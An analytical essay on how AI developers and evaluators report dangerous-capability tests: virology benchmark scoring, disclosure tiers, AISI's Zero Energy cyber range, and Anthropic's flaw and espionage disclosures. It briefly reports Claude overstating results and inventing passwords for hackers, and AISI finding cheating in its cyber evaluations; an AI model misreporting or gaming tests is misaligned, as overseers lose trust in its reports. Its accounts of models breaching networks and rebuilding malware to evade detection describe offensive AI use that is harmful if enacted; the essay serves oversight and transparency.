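Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. Test-takers have to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment, which takes practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. Many of the questions include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test is still relevant to misuse because someone growing a dangerous virus would run into many of the same problems as someone growing a harmless one.

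SecureBio keeps the questions private but lets AI companies test their models on them. Keeping the questions private reduces the hazard and also protects the test. Questions on the public internet tend to end up in the text companies use to train their models, and a model may then score high only because it has seen the answers.

Götting and colleagues gave the questions to expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialities. They got 22.1% right on average. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%, which was better than 94% of the virologists but would look like a poor score without the human results for comparison.

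A low expert score may mean that the questions are very hard, or that other experts disagree with some of the official answers. Anyone with the questions could investigate this, but everyone else has to rely on the evaluator's account of how specialists wrote and checked them.

OpenAI's own report on o3 gave a different result. It used an early version of the test in which the model picks one right answer from a list, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a version in which the model must pick out every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. With a list of five statements, a guesser has one chance in five of finding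 the single right answer but only one in 32 of judging all five correctly. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1. SecureBio published its recommendation after that report came out.

The number of questions matters as well. If we treat the 322 questions as a random sample of all those that somebody might have asked, the margin of error on a score of 44% is

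1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 322) ≈ 0.054,

or about five points either way. The margin on the difference between two such scores is about 7.5 points, so the nine-point gap between o3 and o1 is just large enough to trust. With 101 questions the margin on the difference grows to about 13 points, and the same gap could be luck, although an evaluator who compares the two models question by question can do somewhat better.

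That matters for the newer results, which come from the questions without images. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026) used 101 of them. It found that Code World Model, an open-source programming model, did no better than other open-source models but roughly matched the expert virologists. In November the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed Beam among the highest scorers, again on text alone. Its version of the test has 279 questions, of which 107 don't need images. A single table of all these results would mix four sets of questions and two ways of marking.

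Reed and colleagues describe the experts' score as a natural threshold below which risk can be ruled out. A higher score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the test measures knowledge and a novice would still have to do the laboratory work. It mostly removes one reason to think the model is safe. Few strong models are still likely to score below the experts.

For the same reason, a company should say before the test which result would change its mind. Otherwise it can find a comforting explanation for any score. OpenAI sets what it calls indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave a threshold for each test. Reed and colleagues also wanted to know how a company would combine the results of several tests. If a model passes two thresholds and misses three, a reader can't tell from the individual thresholds what the company would conclude.

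### Safeguards and effort

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters. If a tester leaves these safeguards on, refusals can count as wrong answers, so the score can understate what the model knows. With the safeguards off, the score shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish both scores.

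It includes a small demonstration with models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70 to 75% on a set of chemistry questions. When the testers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only the chemistry scores would have made the two models look equally risky.

The tester's effort affects the score too. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it includes writing good instructions, giving the model software tools and letting it work for longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of letting seven models work for longer on breaking into simulated networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the tester.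 Two evaluators can therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

### Who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief sorts 18 kinds of information from biology evaluations into its three tiers. The middle tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. The most restricted tier is for those responsible for guarding against the danger, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. For eight of the 18, the brief says the right tier may depend on what the test finds.

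| Tier | Item | What the brief recommends | Depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | State it clearly | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | Name the general field and perhaps the sub-field | No |
| Public | High-level methods | Give the type of study and, for a benchmark, one example question with hazardous parts removed | No |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | Report them in full | No |
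| Public | Participant profile | Describe the expertise of the people who took part | No |
| Public | Models tested | Name them, without drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Publish harmless ones | Yes |
| Public | Analysis methodology | Explain the calculations | Yes |
| Public | Key high-level findings | Give accuracy, human performance and general risk level | Yes |
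| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Report them in full | No |
| Public | Study limitations | Admit them | No |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models | Share them, but keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Share designs and datasets too sensitive or proprietary to publish | No |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis | Share what the results imply about risk | Yes |
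| Trusted networks | Model enhancements | Share how testers strengthened the model | Yes |
| Private | Specific model vulnerabilities | Tell only those who need the information for a decision | Yes |
| Private | Training data | Keep private the data that made the model better at the biology test | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Limit them to developers, evaluators and national security bodies | No |

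The brief allows vulnerabilities in the private tier to be shared more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. This resembles the sunset clause that Keim wanted for the botulinum sequence.

The brief is less clear about naming models. It advises against naming a model if the test found an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, but elsewhere it favours naming any model that is already public, because outside security experts could then help. A company whose public model has such a weakness could cite the brief to justify either naming the model or withholding its name.

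If a company decides what to publish based on the result, readers can draw conclusions from what is missing. Suppose one in ten of a company's releases crosses a danger threshold, and the company always leaves out its detailed findings when that happens. It also leaves them out of one in five of its other releases for unrelated reasons, such as lack of time. A reader who notices the gap should raise their estimate of the chance that the model crossed the threshold from 10% to about 36%. If the company never had unrelated reasons, the omission would reveal that the model had crossed it. Readers would have little need to guess if the company published the overall risk level every time, which the brief suggests doing even after a worrying result.

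Some experts quoted in the brief want companies to be more open about every item when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that such a result leaves less to hide, and that outsiders need to be able to check claims of safety. Another reason to agree with them is that one success shows that a model can do something, whereas a failure may mean only that the tester gave up too early.

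Next year's model may be able to answer a question that this year's model can't, and once the question is published, nobody can make it private again. This weakens the argument that there is less to hide. There is a stronger case for publishing how much effort the tester made and how the answers were marked than for publishing the questions themselves.

The experts disagreed most openly, however, about effort. To judge whether a tester gave up too early, an outsider needs to know how the tester enhanced the model, for example with extra training or software tools. But instructions for making a model better at a biology test may also help an attacker make it better at biology. Many experts wanted the enhancements published anyway, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put them in the middle tier. It suggests that a company might publish the number of hours spent or a general principle,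 such as the use of tools. The number of hours would help outsiders a good deal, because a claim that a model can't do something deserves less trust after three hours' work than after three months'. It would be of almost no use to an attacker.

### STREAM and the outside reader

Five months after the Forum's brief, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM (ChemBio), a more demanding standard for reporting chemistry and biology benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could do well on it by perfectly describing a bad test.

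Its criteria fall into six groups. For threat relevance, a report should explain which danger the test relates to, which results would rule that danger in or out, and what a typical question and answer look like. For test construction, it should give the number and type of questions, how specialists made the answer key, and who or what marked the answers. For elicitation, it should give the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques used to get the model to show the ability. For performance, it should give average or best scores with their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.

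In the baseline group, a company should report who the human participants were, how the evaluator recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. If it has no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison. In the last group, interpretation, it should give an overall conclusion and the evidence that would have overturned it. It should also predict near-term performance, say how long staff had to study the results before release, and report any notable disagreements about them.

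STREAM and the Forum agree on much, including the example question. They differ most over elicitation, which STREAM recommends describing publicly in sufficient detail. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave it out, give it to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement, which they call an attestation, in the report. The public then knows that someone without the company's interests has seen the missing material, and what they concluded.

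An attestation can address a specific worry, such as whether the testers tried hard enough, but it is less useful for catching mistakes that nobody thought to ask about. An outsider could have watched OpenAI run the virology test on o3 and truthfully attested that the company ran it as described. Readers would still not have learned that the easier format hid an improvement, which was discovered because SecureBio ran the test again in another format. A second evaluator needs the questions to do that.

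AI companies publish their test results in model reports or system cards, and some laws now require summaries. In October 2025 Reed and colleagues scored three of these reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately and then settled their differences with the third author, and the companies had a chance to object. STREAM has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking.

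Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. No single test met as many as 16. OpenAI's best-reported test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. Each company left out things that another included. Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

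All three reports behind these figures came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies had not broken any rule. But all three companies belong to the Forum, whose brief had recommended in March that reports include an example question, and none of the reports did. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may fear revealing something sensitive or letting future models train on the question. Printing a single question with the pathogen's name removed addresses both fears fairly well, and OpenAI had done something similar in a 2024 study.

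The comparison also shows how easily a baseline can mislead readers. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and came within the plausible margin of error on three others. But they note that the virologists took the harder version of VCT, which requires finding every correct answer, while Gemini took the easier one. The VCT comparison therefore favors Gemini, and a reader who saw only the two bars would not know that.

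The two reports from 2026 at least state which virology questions they left out. This is slightly better than publishing a score with no explanation, and it reveals nothing that needs to stay secret.

### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

On December 1, 2026, AISI published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated network, or cyber range, belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range had no deliberately planted way in, unlike AISI's earlier ones.

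The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

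Success in all 12 runs does not prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still get 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty. Even a 78% success rate would alarm most people who run a network.

The published budget matters more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. One run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which suggests roughly 22 million tokens if cost is proportional to token use. The 10-million-token limit that evaluators have sometimes used would probably have stopped even that run before it finished, and they might have concluded that the model could not do the task.

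AISI was open about the test conditions, which Zorz (2026) lists in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Several made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, one built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a set-up error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

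AISI's summary describes the models' methods only in general terms. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on fields such as cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. In terms of the lock example, the summary gives a measurement with a comparison and names a few fields of study that are too broad to help the burglar much.

A minister could learn a lot from these figures. An outside body found that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models, so the warning doesn't rest on the company's word. The price is also easy to understand, because $168 would buy about an hour and twenty minutes of work at the $1,000 a day assumed for the burglar's specialist. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and easier range. Claude Mythos Preview was the first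 model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's report in April.

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that customers face, so the result doesn't show that any OpenAI customer could do this today. It is more relevant to models that anyone can download, because users can often remove their safeguards. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that such models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks. It warned that this gap might not predict how soon they would match the most recent advances, but the estimate still gives the minister a rough idea of how little time there may be to prepare.

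The government advice that came with the success rate is more useful to a network defender than the rate itself. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Defenders can do both without knowing how the models broke in.

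The running times are also useful to defenders. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took no more than 15.4 hours, so a company that checks its security alerts once a day could easily be too late. A team that watches all night might have a chance, but Zero Energy can't measure how good a chance because nobody was defending the network. A defender's real network will also differ from this small simulated one, which had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. If any of the models' new techniques would work against real products, the manufacturers need the details privately, as the lock manufacturer did.

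Publishing only scores is hardest on rival evaluators, because a success rate doesn't help them build the same test. They can, however, run a different test on the same models and see whether the results agree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives scores from another security evaluator's tests. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges at the most difficult level, called elite.

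Both evaluators found that the newer model was much better, and neither had to show the other how to attack anything. AISI measured a larger improvement, from no successes to all successes, while Irregular's scores rose by 15 to 49 percentage points on the sets where either model scored at all. A single range with one goal can make steady improvement look sudden, because a model that gets nine-tenths of the way still fails. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, possibly because there were few challenges or because the difficulty labels suit human experts better than models.

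The rival would also want to know whether every success was genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and an outsider can't detect cheating from a success rate alone. An independent evaluator could read the records of the Zero Energy runs and publish an attestation without exposing any of the techniques. An attestation wouldn't fix the set-up error, but AISI could correct it and run the models again. The new success rate would be as safe to publish as the old one.

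## Two Anthropic cybersecurity disclosures: unpatched software flaws and an espionage campaign

AISI's Zero Energy test used the network of a fictional company, so AISI could publish the success rate without exposing a real victim. Anthropic had a harder problem in April 2026, because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in real software, which attackers could exploit until somebody fixed them. Five months earlier, the company had reported an espionage campaign by hackers who used Claude. Both times, Anthropic told the public how big the danger was and gave the details to a smaller group. This worked fairly well for the flaws, but it left many defenders with little they could use against the hackers.

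### Thousands of flaws and a few examples

On April 7, 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic therefore offered the model at first only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so they could start repairs before attackers had anything similar.

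Anthropic published statistics about the flaws instead of their details. Claude had rated the severity of each flaw, and security contractors working for Anthropic checked 198 of the ratings by hand. Their ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the pattern held, more than a thousand of the remaining flaws were critical and thousands more were high-severity.

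Some critics thought 198 reviewed flaws were far too few. That would be enough for a random sample, since the margin of error on 89% would be about four percentage points. But Anthropic sends the flaws that look most serious to its reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical of the rest. Anthropic also paid the reviewers.

Carlini and colleagues could describe a few flaws that developers had already patched, which let outsiders check at least part of their account. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for nearly every large online service, for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total, and that the single run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50.

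The difference between those two prices roughly shows how much a hint is worth. An attacker who knew exactly where to look might pay about $50, while one who knew only the product's name might pay up to $20,000. This somewhat exaggerates the saving, because the $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, and a run aimed at the right place can still fail.

Anthropic showed how well the model could turn a flaw into a working attack by using flaws in the Linux operating system that developers had patched more than a year before, so readers could judge the model's skill without learning about unpatched flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the model might have read about these flaws in training, but they doubted that this explained the results.

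They were less careful with one unpatched flaw, in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers apart. They withheld the product's name but gave its general type, an unusual feature of how it was built, and the broad kind of error. In the lock example, this would be the fourth level of detail, the class of method, with the maker's name removed. Leaving out a name hides little if only a few products fit the description. The claim about every major browser is safer because, although everyone can list the major browsers, attackers already assumed they had undiscovered flaws.

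### How a hash commitment works

The April post also contained more than a dozen hash commitments. A hash commitment is a short code that someone computes from a secret document and publishes immediately, so that others can later check that the document has not changed.

Suppose the company that tested the door lock wants to be able to prove next year that it knew about the weakness today. It writes a file describing the weakness and adds a long string of random characters. Then it runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a code of fixed length, and publishes only the code. Once the manufacturer has repaired the lock, the company publishes the whole file, including the random characters. Anyone can then run the same function on the file, and if the result matches the published code, the company had that file when it published the code.

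The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file except by guessing, and the random characters make guessing hopeless. Without them, a burglar who suspected that the document said only "The weakness is in lock A", or the same about lock B, C or D, could hash all four sentences and see which one matched.

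The company might also try to cheat, by preparing two files with the same code and later revealing whichever suits it. The codes in Anthropic's post are 224 bits long. Finding two files that share one would take about

2¹¹² ≈ 5 × 10³³ attempts,

which would keep a billion computers busy for about 165,000 years if each made a trillion attempts a second.

Until the company reveals the document, however, the code is evidence of almost nothing, because the company could have hashed any text. Readers can't tell whether the flaw is real or serious, or whether an AI model found it, and a hundred codes are no evidence of a hundred flaws. Unlike a hash, a zero-knowledge proof, which Google used for its hidden quantum circuits, can establish that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. The code shows that the document existed by a certain date only if someone outside the company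 saved a copy of the code at the time, because otherwise the company could have written the document later.

A less obvious trick is for a company to commit to a hundred guesses and reveal only those that turn out to be right. Every revealed document would match its code, so readers can detect the trick only if they can see how many codes the company never opened.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. But a flaw can wait in the queue for a long time before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic could provide evidence sooner by giving maintainers the exact file behind each code. A maintainer could then publicly confirm that the code matched a real flaw without naming the flaw.

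### Critics and the wait for evidence

Within a week of the announcement, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* attacked it at length. The blogger searched Anthropic's 244-page technical report on the model for a list of the flaws, a breakdown by severity and a false-positive rate, and found none. The claim of thousands of flaws appeared only in Anthropic's blog post and announcement. The Glasswing partners supplied friendly quotations, but no partner had confirmed a specific flaw.

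Carlini and colleagues had already conceded in their post that leaving out names and technical details made some of their claims hard to verify. They offered the hash commitments to hold themselves to account. This was a fair answer to the charge that they might be making things up, but readers would have to wait months to check, so a minister or head of security deciding what to do in April had to rely mainly on Anthropic's word.

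The blogger also found a problem with one of the numbers Anthropic did publish. Mythos Preview produced working attacks on part of the Firefox browser 181 times, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. But Anthropic's technical report shows that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 181 successes were therefore much weaker evidence of general skill than 181 attacks on different flaws would have been.

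The blogger went too far in concluding that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Part of the evidence for that conclusion was a test by AISLE, an AI security company, in which all eight of the smaller models it tried recognised the patched flaw that Anthropic had publicised in the FreeBSD operating system. But the test pointed the models at a known flaw, which removes most of the search. AISI also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated network, The Last Ones. This is independent evidence of unusual ability, although nobody was defending that network.

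Still, AISLE could run its test only because Anthropic had described a patched flaw in full. Such descriptions are therefore more useful to other researchers than hashes, at least until Anthropic publishes the details behind the hashes.

### A ledger that fills in over time

Anthropic has since supplied much of what the blogger looked for. Its public dashboard, updated on November 2, includes a ledger of 7,349 entries, and each entry becomes more detailed as the repair proceeds (Anthropic, 2026).

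| Stage | What the public sees | What the maintainers have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet reported the flaw | The hash and a commitment date | Nothing |
| Anthropic has sent its report | The status, severity ratings and discovery date as well | The full report |
| The disclosure window has closed | The project, the kind of flaw and its identifier as well | The full report |
| Anthropic has withdrawn the entry | The hash and date, with a mark to show the withdrawal | Whatever Anthropic had already sent |

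Keeping withdrawn entries on the list is a good defence against selective revealing, because readers can count them. Anthropic runs the page, so this defence depends on outsiders saving copies. The commitment dates are weaker evidence, since they come from Anthropic's own records and, as Anthropic notes, may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants proof of timing has to use the day an archived copy first showed the entry.

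By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629 of these flaws, or about 12%. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. These figures go back to November 2025 and cover all the Claude models that Anthropic used to look for flaws, including Mythos Preview. They are good evidence that Claude models find real flaws in large numbers, but they can't be used to confirm how many Mythos Preview alone had found by April.

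Six outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through this check. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without it, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and warned that these might include false alarms. If these reports were wrong as often as the candidates the firms examined, about 185 would be false alarms.

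Even the 94.2% needs some care, since it includes real flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix because they do little harm in practice. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. A patch is also better evidence for a sceptic, because whoever wrote it usually has no reason to flatter Anthropic and had to understand the flaw to repair it.

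A project's maintainers receive full reports on their own software, while everyone else sees totals. This division suits the problem because a hospital that runs the affected programs can't repair them itself. The most useful thing it can do is install each patch quickly, and the totals give it enough reason to prepare for more patches than usual. Details of an unpatched flaw would help it only if it could protect itself before the patch arrived, for example by switching off the affected feature.

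Telling the maintainers of each of the 680 projects only about their own flaws also limits the damage from a leak. The bird flu laboratories, by contrast, would all have held the same methods. If each unpatched report had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking before the repair, Anthropic should expect four or five leaks from the 4,458 outstanding reports. Those leaks would be serious for the projects concerned but would not reveal the other flaws.

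Maintainers' time is the main constraint, because many open-source projects depend on a few people, some of them volunteers, and AI can now find flaws much faster than they can fix them. Anthropic also relies on people to check the flaws, so it has a backlog of its own, and it holds many confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported. Nobody can repair those until Anthropic reports them, and another company's model, or an attacker's, may find them in the meantime.

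### The espionage campaign that defenders could not look for

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group of hackers that the company labelled GTG-1002 and believed to be working for the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September and spent ten days working out what it had done. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful.

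Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one stage Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its output.

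The headline figure of 80 to 90% depends on which work is counted. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and that this was the hardest part of the system. If that labour is counted, the human share rises considerably. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. For most readers, that estimate is more useful than the percentage because it compares the campaign with the same work done by people.

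Many security specialists were annoyed that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that let defenders check whether an attacker has been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report offered nothing a defender could act on and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described. The technology news site The Stack collected similar complaints. A researcher known as djnn listed what such a report normally contains, including the attackers' web addresses, the tools they used and a list of techniques in a standard format. Anthropic had not named the widely available hacking tools involved. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included indicators in its own report on suspected Chinese hackers using AI.

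The missing indicators differ from the other details that organisations have withheld in these cases, such as gene sequences and software flaws, which may help someone do harm. An indicator helps identify an attacker but doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack. Publishing it would mainly help that attacker, who would learn that investigators know about it and could change it.

That can be a good reason to keep indicators private during an investigation, but it weakens once the investigator has banned the hackers' accounts, because the hackers then know they have been noticed. Anthropic published its report about two months after detecting the campaign, and openly said in it that it had been watching the hackers. Some indicators may still expose a victim or a confidential source, but the investigator can leave those out.

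The critics were right that the public report left out indicators, but Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. Anthropic had also written that it notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate.

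This arrangement works for a large company that belongs to a sharing network or buys protection from a company that does, but it does less for a small chemical manufacturer that belongs to none. Anthropic could notify the victims it knew about, but it could see only what the hackers did with Claude. If they also broke into a company without using Claude, that company would have had to find the traces itself, knowing from the public report only that such hackers existed. An abstract warning was not enough by the test from the lock example, because the defender's decision depended on whether these particular hackers had been in its network.

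Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for reporting the campaign. She wanted to know how often people had had to step in, where Claude had gone wrong, and which tasks AI had actually sped up. She said the hackers' prompts and code would also help defenders learn. Prompts that worked could also help the next attacker, so Anthropic had a reason to withhold them. A count of interventions or a failure rate would seem less useful to an attacker, and would have helped settle the argument over how autonomous the campaign was. The Meta scientist Yann LeCun had dismissed Anthropic's account as scaremongering to get rival open models regulated.

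### What the 2026 reports added

Anthropic's next two reports partly addressed these complaints. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that is widely used by security teams. Defenders can check such a list for techniques their own systems can't detect.

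The study records 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, usually malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. These accounts tended to score highest on Anthropic's own risk scale. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

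That rise is hard to interpret because Guru and colleagues chose accounts about which they had enough information to fill in the catalogue, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. Outsiders can't recalculate the risk scores, which draw on Anthropic's private records. The techniques are easier to use than the scores because a security team can act on them without accepting Anthropic's risk scale.

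GTG-1002 appears in the study with 30 techniques and the maximum risk score of 100. Some accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues explain that GTG-1002 was unusual because its software let Claude link many steps together with little human help. A standard catalogue of techniques makes reports easy to compare, but the one used here, maintained by the organisation MITRE, has no entry for this feature, which is what made the campaign alarming. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE.

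The study still gave the public no technical indicators. Guru and colleagues anonymized the accounts and wrote that Anthropic shares such indicators with partners in government and industry. A network defender could learn from the study what to watch for in general, but not whether anyone behind the 832 accounts had already entered the defender's network.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives defenders considerably more. Several of its case studies have sections headed "Indicators of compromise", which list details such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the places where they sent stolen data. It names seven pieces of malware belonging to one espionage group that Anthropic linked to Russia, and gives the online handle of one of the group's members. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic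 report finds* describes that group as the most extensive case, with targets in more than 20 government and defence organisations.

Anthropic had evidently decided that publishing indicators could be worth the drawbacks, at least for some groups. Its September report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so it didn't help people who still had questions about GTG-1002.

The Russian case also shows why indicators may be less useful than they were. The group used AI to check whether security products could recognise its malware. When one did, AI agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. A file signature from August may therefore match nothing that the group uses in October. It can still match a file left behind in August, so old indicators help to find past break-ins even when they are poor at stopping new ones. Sharing indicators quickly is important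 because smaller organisations can't search their records for an indicator while it stays in a private network, and many organisations delete those records after a while.

### The PHP leak

The two PHP flaws of October 2026 show what can happen when a partial description of an unpatched flaw gets out by accident. The forum post of October 20 left out the method, and some of its details were wrong. According to Poireault, the post gave both flaws the maximum severity score of 10, while the PHP team rated them 9.2, and it gave the repair date as October 22, which was a day late. The poster later explained that they had not known about any embargo, so they had never promised to keep the flaws secret (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

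PHP's developers responded with their own notice, confirming that they would release fixes at 2 p.m. GMT on October 21 and saying they might release them earlier if details became public or attacks began. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, was among those keeping the flaw secret, but it shipped the fixes to its customers before the agreed time. This was potentially a larger leak than the forum post, which had only described the danger, because a fix can lead an attacker to the flaw itself. Gooding (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's complaint in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports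 of attacks had justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before the official release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says Amazon saw them first, four days before the patches. If Amazon was right, someone outside the group had at least part of the method before the forum post appeared, either through an earlier leak or by finding the flaw independently.

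Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote at the end of October that defenders had largely averted the wave of mass hacks that many people feared. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. The outcome can't settle that question, because taking sites offline and patching quickly may be the reason so little happened.

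The leaked description was probably more useful to attackers than it would have been a few years earlier. It confirmed that a critical flaw existed and listed affected versions going back to PHP 5, released in 2004. An attacker could infer that the flaw was probably in code that had remained since then, and could use an AI model to search that code. Whittaker credits the security firm Calif with using AI to build working attacks in 2026, two years after PHP's own developers had failed to find one.

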